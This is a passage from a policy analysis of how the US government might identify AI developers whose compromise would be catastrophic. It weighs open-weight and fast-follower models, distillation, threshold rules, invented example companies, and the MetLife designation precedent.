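Duties would have to fall on the American companies that host, adapt or use the models. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product and where they came from. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would depend on the record, because utilities would need it to identify which products they use contain those models.

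The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment spread through small and rural American networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a copy of Qwen on an American server needn't send anything to China, and the committees accept that running it there greatly reduces the risk to user data. DoorDash also said it could almost immediately replace most of the Chinese models it used. But a renamed model inside someone else's software is much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a tower.

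Users of a downloaded model can become more dependent on its developer even while their copy keeps working. Stanford researchers have warned that countries could come to rely on Chinese models even though they can download the weights, Quartz reports. A company that builds its products around Qwen will want the next version, which may come with worse terms. The House committees say new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

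A ban also reduces resilience. In the most recent independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A hospital that had to give up a Chinese model might switch to a hosted American one, which could become unavailable in an outage. The committees want a national effort to develop American open-weight models, and Congress has considered a bill to promote them, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Until those models improve, it would be sensible to limit a ban to functions where tampering could kill people or stop an essential service.

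### How existing rules treat openness

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from part of its rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to keep technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, not charge for it, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use.

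The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires large users to get a further licence. Developers that use the new Chinese licences the House committees describe could therefore lose the exemption.

The exemption doesn't cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An open model that crosses the Act's compute threshold therefore normally carries much the same duties as a closed one.

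Under the EU guidelines, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $18 million in rented H100 time at $2 per chip-hour. The emergency-call firm might spend a few thousand dollars, far below that level. The rule covers companies that come close to training their own model, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone depends on an adaptation.

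California's SB 53 applies the same compute and revenue tests to open and closed developers. Even twice Z.ai's 2025 revenue would be too little to make it a large developer under the law. Executive Order 14409 offers voluntary testing before release, which is especially valuable for open models because publication is irreversible, while a closed developer can still restrict a model if the NSA finds a danger later. But a Chinese developer like Z.ai has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model.

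### Whether to exempt open developers

The main argument against an exemption is that it could reward a developer for releasing a dangerous model. A closed developer might be on the Section 9 list because a thief could use its best model to attack power companies. If the developer then publishes the weights, theft is no longer a reason to list it, even though any criminal can now get the model without stealing it. Relatedly, Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that open models show the limits of safeguards the developer controls.

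This is a good argument for rules about release, but a weaker one for keeping the developer on the list. Publication is a business decision, not a cybersecurity incident, and protecting the developer's servers afterwards wouldn't stop people from using the published model. Since a Section 9 listing imposes no security duties, hardly any company would give away an expensive model just to escape one. The incentive would be stronger if listed developers later had to get licences or undergo expensive audits, but Congress could make those duties depend on a model's abilities before release, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by publishing.

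The opposite worry is that listing would burden developers that have little revenue and no secret weights to protect from theft. A university group that publishes one small model might have to answer officials' questions about hospitals it has never dealt with. It might then decide not to publish its next model, and hospitals would lose a fallback they could run on their own machines. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that even GLM-5.3's hacking abilities can help people defend their own systems.

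Closed developers also have a commercial interest in this debate. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage. Officials should therefore give more weight to CAISI's tests than to a competitor's tests, though a competitor can still be right.

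Completely exempting open-weight developers would be a mistake, because they can have a valuable unpublished model or a release process that hundreds of essential services rely on. When many critical operators run a developer's model, the government has good reason to identify the systems that produce and publish it. If the developer is small and American, the government could pay for secure signing of releases and independent checks of the training data, and leave the record-keeping to the hosts and operators that use the model.

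## Fast followers

A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability some months after the leaders, usually at lower cost. Current examples are Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fast followers affect which developers count as critical because stealing a leader's weights does less harm once a thief could get an equally good model elsewhere.

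Many followers publish their weights, but some, including Meta, don't always do so. Meta offers its Muse Spark model only through a programming interface. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, Muse Spark scored 155 in April, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A US list could usefully include a follower like Meta. The Chinese followers matter mainly because they limit how long a thief would keep an advantage from stealing an American model.

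### How many months behind

Testers measure lag by finding the first leading model that scored as well as the follower's model and counting the months between the two releases. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that this differs from the gap in scores between the follower's model and today's best model. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was still nine points ahead on the same index.

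The main estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, CAISI (2026), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). An older estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

| Who measured | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, on its overall index | 4 months |
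| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on an index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| METR, 2025 | DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, on software tasks of different lengths | Roughly half a year |

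CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results and looks up when American models reached the follower's ability. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore have about a 7 per cent chance.

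The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag more than the statistics do. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked two months behind instead of eight. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a shorter lag on public tests (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months). Some developers may have trained on the public tests, so the private results are probably more accurate.

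The lag also varies by skill. In tests by Anthropic's red team, quoted by the blogger Willison, GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4 per cent of trials. Claude Mythos Preview, which is about four months older, did so in 6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on that skill in about four months, although it is six or seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader hacking index.

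The sharpest disagreement was over how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the United States had lost its lead. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. After the release, the newsletter Interconnects estimated the lag at three to five months, and Mowshowitz guessed six in *On Kimi K3*.

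All these figures compare released models. Leaders also hold stronger unreleased ones, so the followers' distance from the best model in existence is greater.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer trains its own model on the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to find the solutions. A model learning by trial and reward may attempt a hard problem hundreds of times before solving it, while a distilled model can learn from a worked solution immediately. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

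Followers reach similar scores with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on its index. Five months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 falls below both the European and American compute thresholds. Better training methods presumably account for part of the reduction, but these figures don't show how much is due to them and how much to distillation.

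In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and reached the models through a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from. The agencies call such distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

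Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so that data could have shaped only the last weeks of training.

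Others give distillation less credit. Interconnects credits Kimi K3 to a laboratory that scaled up known methods well, and Mowshowitz calls the model only "somewhat distilled". According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, on the same base model. Z.ai has an obvious incentive to play down distillation, and the agencies report that it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year.

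A rough calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, that is 16 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on all of that data once would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or a two-thousandth of Kimi K2.5's total training compute. Distillation therefore can't replace the long initial run in which a model learns language and facts. But it may replace much of the expensive trial and error that comes afterwards, when a small amount of good data can greatly improve a model.

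How long followers lag behind leaders depends partly on how much they rely on distillation. Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, followers should fall further behind as leaders block distillation, but blocking it will change little if followers mostly rely on their own engineering.

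The countermeasures could also hurt essential services. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. If 400 hospitals lost their usual model and switched to a rival on the same morning, the rival might mistake them for distillers and alter their answers. To avoid this, a developer would need to know in advance which customers are hospitals.

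### What a lag means when progress is fast

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, then

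follower's horizon = leader's horizon × 2^(−lag / 3.6)

A lag of 7.2 months is two doublings, so the follower has a quarter of the leader's horizon. If the leader's model can do 24-hour tasks, the follower's can do 6-hour tasks, but the follower will reach 24 hours just 7.2 months after the leader did. Both figures are correct, so people can cite the quarter to play down followers or the 7.2 months to raise the alarm.

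A given lag in months leaves a follower further behind in ability when progress is faster. If horizons doubled every 7.2 months, a follower 7.2 months behind would have half the leader's horizon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A follower could therefore cut its lag in months and still fall further behind in ability.

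Followers may not keep pace. Suppose a follower starts with a quarter of the leader's horizon and doubles it every 4.5 months, while the leader doubles its own every 3.6 months. After 18 months, the follower has an eighth of the leader's horizon, and its lag has grown from 7.2 to 10.8 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them.

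Time horizons mostly measure software work. Officials concerned about theft would need to do the same calculation for hacking or biology, where the doubling time could be quite different.

### A fixed line, a relative line and a top three

Officials could list every developer whose best model passes a fixed threshold, every developer whose best model is within some distance of the leading one, or a fixed number of top developers. The three rules can give very different lists.

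Suppose five developers all double their horizons every 3.6 months. Ames leads with a 24-hour horizon. Burke is 1 month behind, Cole 3, Dunn 7.2 and Ellis 12. At month 12, Dunn finds a better training method and jumps to 2 months behind Ames.

| Month | Fixed line of 48 hours | At least half the best horizon | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | Ames, Burke, Cole | Ames, Burke, Cole |
| 6 | Ames, Burke | Ames, Burke, Cole | Ames, Burke, Cole |
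| 12 | Ames, Burke, Cole, Dunn | Ames, Burke, Cole, Dunn | Ames, Burke, Dunn |
| 24 | All five | Ames, Burke, Cole, Dunn | Ames, Burke, Dunn |

Every developer eventually crosses the fixed line. By month 24, Ames's horizon is more than 2,400 hours, about 50 times the 48-hour line. Counting every developer as critical is right if a 48-hour model is still as dangerous as it was at the start, but defenders may have used the two years to fix the flaws such a model could find.

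Under the relative line, Ellis is never listed, although by month 24 its model has five times the horizon that officials first thought dangerous. Real followers can be dangerous too. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind on hacking, but Epoch AI reports that it turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

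A top-three rule gives officials a predictable amount of work, but it removes Cole because of something Dunn did, even though Cole's weights are just as dangerous as they were the day before. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese developers. A list of the top three American developers might stay stable for a while, but a list drawn from a crowded field would change constantly.

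The rules also rest on different assumptions about what a theft adds when several developers have the same capability, and which assumption is right depends on who the thief is. Under the fixed line, a theft from the fifth developer to have the capability is as serious as a theft from the first. The other two rules rest on the assumption that a capability stops being worth protecting once enough rivals have moved past it.

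If a foreign government has a fast follower of its own, stealing the leader's weights saves it roughly the time by which that follower lags. If the follower is 7.2 months behind Ames, stealing Ames's weights immediately quadruples the time horizon of the best model the government has, but the follower would have reached that level in 7.2 months anyway. Stolen methods could help for longer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

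If four companies each hold a dangerous model, a criminal gang can do the full harm by stealing any one of them, and it has four places to try. The harm from a theft falls sharply only when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Before then, a theft also takes away time that defenders could have used. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

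If the concern is model theft, the best of these rules is therefore a fixed threshold that officials drop once an equally capable model is free to download. Whether any developer has released such a model matters much more than how many developers have one.

### Joining and leaving the list

If a developer's horizon is growing steadily, officials can estimate when it will reach a fixed line:

months to the line = 3.6 × log2(line / current horizon)

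At this rate, a developer whose horizon is a quarter of the line would reach it in about seven months. Officials could notify the developer then and tell it what protection its weights will need. Section 9's annual review would be too slow, because horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a developer at a tenth of the line in one review could reach it by the next.

The real notice could be much shorter than seven months, because progress can come in jumps. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Officials may also lack early results for many followers, because the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

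New duties usually come with a grace period, and here it should run before the developer meets the criteria. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. If a newly listed developer had six months to secure its weights, they could lack adequate protection for nearly the whole time they were worth stealing. Officials could allow more time for paperwork such as annual reports.

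Delisting needs a margin for error. If a developer joined the list at half the best horizon and left as soon as it fell below half, a lucky test result could put it back on a month later. Officials could wait until it had stayed below a quarter for two reviews. They would also need to choose the tests in advance, because the choice can decide whether a developer is listed. DeepSeek's own benchmarks imply that it is two months behind the leader, while CAISI puts the lag at eight months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those lags correspond to 68 and 21 per cent of the leader's horizon, so a half-of-best rule would include DeepSeek only on the first figure.

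If a leading developer stopped just short of a fixed line that was still in force, it would have about a tenth of the best horizon after a year, assuming its rivals kept doubling theirs. If the line were instead set at half the best horizon, a developer could stay below it indefinitely, at 45 per cent, by remaining about four months behind the leader. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models are already about that far behind. A developer could avoid either line with less sacrifice by releasing a weakened model and keeping the strong one for its own use, unless officials tested the strong one too.

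### Security duties for followers

Listing only the leading developers would leave out poorly secured followers, which thieves might target instead. Suppose four leading developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of having a dangerous model stolen, and a follower with an equally dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 26 per cent. Halving the risk at all four leaders would reduce that only to 23 per cent, while cutting the follower's risk to 5 per cent would reduce it to 12 per cent.

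The numbers are invented, and a follower isn't necessarily less secure than a leader. A follower with less money and fewer security staff probably is, but a large company that is late to AI, such as Meta, may well protect its model weights better than a young company in the lead.

The opposing argument is that strict duties would be too expensive for followers. Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's sales. A programme costing $50 million a year would take nearly half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but would hardly affect a company earning tens of billions. If such costs drove followers out of business, customers would have fewer fallbacks during an outage, and leaders could charge more.

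Judging by revenue makes this problem look worse than it is, since investors will often pay for security at a company they expect to grow. The argument is also about duties, and a Section 9 listing imposes none. The government could list every developer with a dangerous capability that nobody has published, even if Congress later imposed full audits only on the largest developers.

Any binding duty for a follower should cover the dangerous model and the methods used to develop it, but not the rest of the business. With seven months' notice, a small developer could rent space in a data centre that already met the standard instead of building its own.

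## Combining the tests: six example developers compared

No single test identifies every developer whose compromise could be catastrophic, so officials would have to combine several. The six companies compared here are invented, with numbers chosen so that the tests give different results, and they show what each combination gets wrong.

### The six companies

Alder is the leading closed developer. It runs the most popular chatbot in the United States and sells the model behind it to hospitals, banks and utilities.

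Birch is a laboratory with 60 staff and no products. Its unreleased general-purpose model is better at hacking than Alder's, thanks to an efficient training method and very long thinking time when it runs. The model has already found flaws in power companies' control software that nobody else knows about.

Cedar publishes its model's weights. Few people use Cedar's own chatbot, but hospitals that perform a tenth of their sector's essential functions run the model on their own computers.

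Elm is a fast follower, about seven months behind Alder. It keeps its weights private, although its best model is only about as capable as the one Cedar gives away.

Hazel has 45 employees. Its small model forecasts electricity demand and identifies which circuits control rooms should switch. The model runs on Hazel's servers, and software at 30 utilities in one region queries it every few minutes.

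Rowan makes a phone app that uses Alder's model to edit holiday photographs and write captions for them. Strictly speaking, Rowan isn't a developer, because it has never trained a model, but a test based on users could still cover it.

The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure US states use. To pass the capability test, a company's best model, released or not, must break into a hardened test network in at least three of ten attempts with its safeguards off. The user threshold is 34 million Americans a month, a tenth of the population. The dependence threshold is $5 billion of lost output in essential services, after allowing for tested fallbacks. The $5 billion figure is invented, since no American law sets one.

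The dependence figures use the same formula as the Orrin example. If Hazel's service disappeared, 4 per cent of the electricity sector's essential functions would lose a quarter of their output for the 30 days it takes to switch:

0.04 × 0.25 × $20 billion × 30 = $6 billion

Cedar's figure is for tampering. If the hospitals discovered a backdoor in their copies and turned them off, they would lose 30 per cent of the affected output for a month:

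0.10 × 0.30 × $8 billion × 30 = $7.2 billion

If Cedar merely went out of business, the loss would be about $100 million, because the copies would keep running.

| Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Break-ins in ten attempts | US monthly users | Loss to essential services | Section 9 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^27: passes | 10: passes | 150 million: passes | $9 billion: passes | Probably meets it |
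| Birch | 7 × 10^25: fails | 10: passes | None: fails | None: fails | Doubtful |
| Cedar | 1.3 × 10^26: passes | 0: fails | 2 million: fails | $7.2 billion: passes | Arguable |
| Elm | 1.2 × 10^26: passes | 0: fails | 12 million: fails | $0.4 billion: fails | Fails |
| Hazel | 2 × 10^21: fails | 0: fails | 600: fails | $6 billion: passes | Probably meets it |
| Rowan | None: fails | No model: fails | 50 million: passes | None: fails | Fails |

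On these facts, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Hazel belong on a list of some kind, and Elm and Rowan don't. Alder belongs there for any of the three kinds of compromise, Birch for theft, Cedar for tampering, and Hazel for an outage or tampering.

### Why the tests disagree

Cedar and Elm get the same result on the compute test, since their largest training runs differ by less than a tenth, but they differ on hospitals. Both are close enough to the compute threshold that an accounting choice, such as leaving out a failed run, could drop either of them below it. Birch, which has the most dangerous model of the six, falls 30 per cent short of the threshold.

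Birch passes only the capability test. It scores zero on the dependence test because its model supports no essential service. It also fails the Section 9 standard. Theft of the model's weights could plausibly lead to a regional blackout, but the order covers only systems that are already vital, and nobody outside the laboratory uses Birch's model.

Elm is the closest call. Zero successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, so officials can't conclude that Elm's model is harmless. But a thief would gain little from stealing it while Cedar's comparable model is free to download. If Elm's next model passes the test and no published model does, Elm will belong on the list.

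Hazel fails the compute test by a factor of 50,000, so no plausible adjustment of that threshold would include it. Its $6 billion loss would be worse than Alder's $9 billion in one respect, because it would fall on one region instead of being spread across a country that produces more than $80 billion a day. If the region accounts for a twentieth of the national economy, it would lose the equivalent of a day and a half of its output. Under Section 9, a regional catastrophe is enough. The order's exclusion for information technology arguably doesn't apply, since Hazel runs its model for utilities as a commercial service.

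The main obstacle to identifying Cedar is that the Secretary may not identify commercial information technology products, and a model that hospitals download and install looks a lot like one. The Secretary could instead try to identify the systems on which Cedar trains and signs its releases, but Cedar would have a respectable argument against that.

Rowan passes the user test because its app is popular. An intruder who altered its captions would embarrass people. An intruder could also use the app to install malicious software on 50 million phones, but the same is true of any popular app, and Rowan's use of AI doesn't increase that danger.

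### Four ways to combine the tests

The table uses only the four tests and leaves out Section 9, which is a judgement about the whole case. For the weighted score, a company gets 30 points for passing the capability test, 30 for dependence, 20 for compute and 20 for users. Officials list any company that scores 50 or more. The quick screen uses only the compute and user tests, and officials then examine any company that passes either one.

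| Rule | Companies listed | Wrong inclusions | Wrong omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test suffices | All six | Elm, Rowan | None |
| All four tests required | Alder | None | Birch, Cedar, Hazel |
| Weighted score of at least 50 | Alder, Cedar | None | Birch, Hazel |
| Cheap screen, then judgement | Alder, Cedar | None | Birch, Hazel |

If passing any one test is enough, officials miss no developer that belongs on the list, but they must measure every developer on every test. The list would also grow each year as more developers crossed the fixed compute threshold. Wrongly including two of the six developers, Elm and Rowan, might be tolerable if the list carried no duties, but both would have good reason to complain if it required annual audits.

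Requiring a developer to meet all four tests produces a list that hardly anyone would dispute but that leaves out most of the danger. It's also the easiest rule to escape. Unless the rule counted affiliates, Alder could spin off its chatbot as a separate company, fail the user test and leave the list while keeping its weights and hospital customers. The EU's rule for suppliers to finance also requires a supplier to meet every numerical threshold, but those thresholds all measure aspects of dependence. It makes some sense to require several signs of the same harm, but not to require signs of unrelated harms.

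If officials lowered the line to 30, the weighted score would pick out the right four developers (Alder, Birch, Cedar and Hazel), but that shows little, because anyone can find scoring weights that fit six cases whose answers are already known. If Elm's app reached 34 million users, its score would rise from 20 to 40, above Birch's 30, though Elm would be no more worth stealing from and no hospital would have come to rely on it. A weighted score lets a high score on one kind of danger offset a low score on another. That may suit a loan application, where every factor bears on whether the borrower will repay, but an app's popularity doesn't make stolen model weights more dangerous.

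The quick screen refers Alder, Cedar, Elm and Rowan to officials, who drop Elm and Rowan after a full review. It misses Birch and Hazel, so officials never get to assess them. Officials could add two other routes to review. Operators of essential services could name any supplier they couldn't replace within a week, which would bring in Hazel. Government testers could refer any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities, and developers could be required to report such models, which might bring in Birch. A developer that told nobody about its model would still be missed.

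With those additions, all six companies get a full examination, so the screen saves no work here. Its benefit comes from removing the companies that nobody would think of including. Suppose there are 300 candidates, 12 of them truly critical, and a full examination is right nine times in ten. If officials examined all 300, they would correctly list about 11 companies and wrongly list about 29. If a screen first cut the field to 30 companies, including 10 of the 12, they would correctly list 9 and wrongly list 2. They would miss two more critical companies than without the screen, but most of the companies they listed would belong there.

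Even careful examiners make mistakes and most candidates are harmless, so a screen reduces wrong inclusions as well as cost. For theft, a looser screen and a longer list may still be better.

### How the United States designated financial companies

The federal government has used a screen followed by judgement before, on companies whose failure might bring down others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or its size, activities and links to other firms, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

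In April 2012 the Council published a three-stage process. A company passed the first stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or assets worth 15 times its equity. Officials expected fewer than 50 companies to pass. In the second stage, the Council studied those companies using public information and data regulators already had. In the third, it asked the remaining companies for their own information and decided.

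Size was thus generally necessary but not sufficient, though the Council reserved the right to examine a company below the thresholds. Whoever screens AI developers would need the same power for cases like Hazel.

The Council designated four companies in all: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the company's designation for three main reasons.

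In its 2012 guidance, the Council promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed that the company was already in distress and considered only what would follow. Collyer faulted the Council for departing from its guidance and denying that it had done so. She didn't hold that the statute itself required an assessment of vulnerability.

The Council also never estimated how much other companies would lose if MetLife failed, or showed that those losses would be large enough to damage the economy. It described ways trouble could spread and treated them as sufficient.

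The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must give some attention to cost. Heavy costs could have made MetLife more likely to fail, which would have defeated the purpose of designating it.

The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. The Council itself released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, after which no company was left.

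In December 2019 the Council issued new guidance that adopted MetLife's position on most points. The Council would try to address risky activities across an industry before singling out companies, and before designating a company it would weigh costs against benefits and estimate the likelihood of distress. It also dropped the numerical first stage. In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council reversed the commitments on activities, costs and likelihood but didn't bring back the numerical stage. The 2023 process has a preliminary study and a detailed one, both based on judgement. The statute doesn't expressly say whether the Council must consider cost and likelihood, so a new administration can rewrite the guidance again.

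Dropping the numerical stage made the process less predictable. Under the 2012 thresholds, a company with $10 billion in assets could tell that the Council was unlikely to look at it, and outsiders could work out which companies were under consideration. AI developers would want the same reassurance, and a published numerical screen is an easy way to provide it.

### What an AI designation would need to survive in court

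A court would probably never review a Section 9 listing as one reviewed MetLife's designation, because the listing imposes no duty on the company and courts usually review only agency decisions that have legal consequences. The MetLife precedent would matter if Congress attached binding duties, such as audits or security standards, to a list of AI developers. Dodd-Frank gives a designated company a right to a hearing and 30 days to sue, and an AI law would probably include similar protections.

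The designating agency would need to say in advance whether it will consider how likely a compromise is, or only how bad it would be, and then keep to that. Leaving likelihood out is defensible for theft, since nobody can estimate with much confidence the chance that a foreign intelligence service gets into a particular laboratory this year. But if the agency promises in its guidance to consider a developer's security and then fails to do so in its decision on Birch, Birch could win on MetLife's argument.

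The agency would also need to quantify the harm. Counting the hospitals that use Alder's model and declaring the total dangerous would repeat the Council's mistake. The agency should show how many hospitals could switch, how long that would take and what would happen to patients in the meantime. The $9 billion in the table partly quantifies the harm, but Alder's lawyers would point out that it is about a ninth of one day's national output. The agency would have a stronger case relying on the theft of Alder's weights, or on deaths in hospitals with no fallback.

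The harm from theft is harder to estimate, but an agency could describe a specific attack, name the kind of target and use tests to show that the model can carry out the hardest steps. A judge is more likely to accept an estimated range with reasons than an unsupported statement that the consequences would be grave.

The agency would have to consider costs in its decision unless Congress said otherwise. A $50 million security programme would be a minor expense for Alder but could bankrupt Hazel, and 30 utilities would then lose the service that the designation was meant to protect. The agency could address this problem by giving Hazel lighter duties or paying for some of the work.

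Classified evidence raises a separate problem. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before losing its property. An AI developer might not have the same right, because a duty to improve security takes away less than a forced sale. Still, an agency would be wise to prepare an unclassified summary of any test result it relied on.

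In 2024, after MetLife's case, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means rather than defer to the agency's reading. If Congress wrote only that an AI developer must be "critical", a judge would ultimately decide what that covers. A statute that named outages, theft and tampering separately would leave much less open to dispute.

### Risk tiers instead of a single line

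An agency can also sort developers into tiers instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes several possible security regimes, drawing on seven existing ones in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In the strictest option, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk general-purpose AI would have to register their models and assess themselves, and would be assigned a tier based on risk. They would then submit a security plan for approval and face inspections and continuing audits.

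A tiered system is another form of screen and judgement. The regulatory threshold for high-risk systems determines which developers are covered, and the tier determines how much they must do. Tiers would help with close calls such as Elm, which could start in a low tier with a few basic duties and move up when its next model was ready, instead of taking on every duty at once.

The option would miss Hazel, because a model that only forecasts electricity demand isn't general-purpose. That limit is reasonable for a regime meant mainly to stop theft and misuse, but it means RAND's tiers couldn't also serve as a list of suppliers that utilities can't do without. Birch would be covered only if it registered, though RAND's enforcement tools include whistleblower reports and penalties, which give a secretive laboratory some reason to do so.

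RAND also describes a programme that would authorise developers to sell to the federal government, with high, medium and low tiers based on the sensitivity of the data and the possible impact. Alder would probably take part. Birch sells nothing, so it would have no reason to join, and the programme would leave out the laboratory most worth stealing from. A third option, certification run by the industry itself, has the same weakness because developers can decline to join. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that the mandatory regime's broad coverage comes with the heaviest burden on industry.

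OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would apply each duty to a different group. "Large frontier developers" would have annual audits. Developers above certain capability thresholds would have periodic technical assessments by certified outsiders. Only the most capable models would need a government evaluation before release, and the government could recommend changes but not block the release. Alder would face all three. Birch has no release to evaluate, but it could still face the assessments, since OpenAI wants them to cover highly capable models that developers use internally.

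OpenAI says the rules should avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and for companies that build on frontier models. That would rightly exempt Rowan, but it would also exempt a company whose product, built on someone else's model, had become essential to hospitals. OpenAI has a fair argument for the exemption, but it also has a commercial interest in it because it sells models to such companies.

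### The White House Accord as a list of companies

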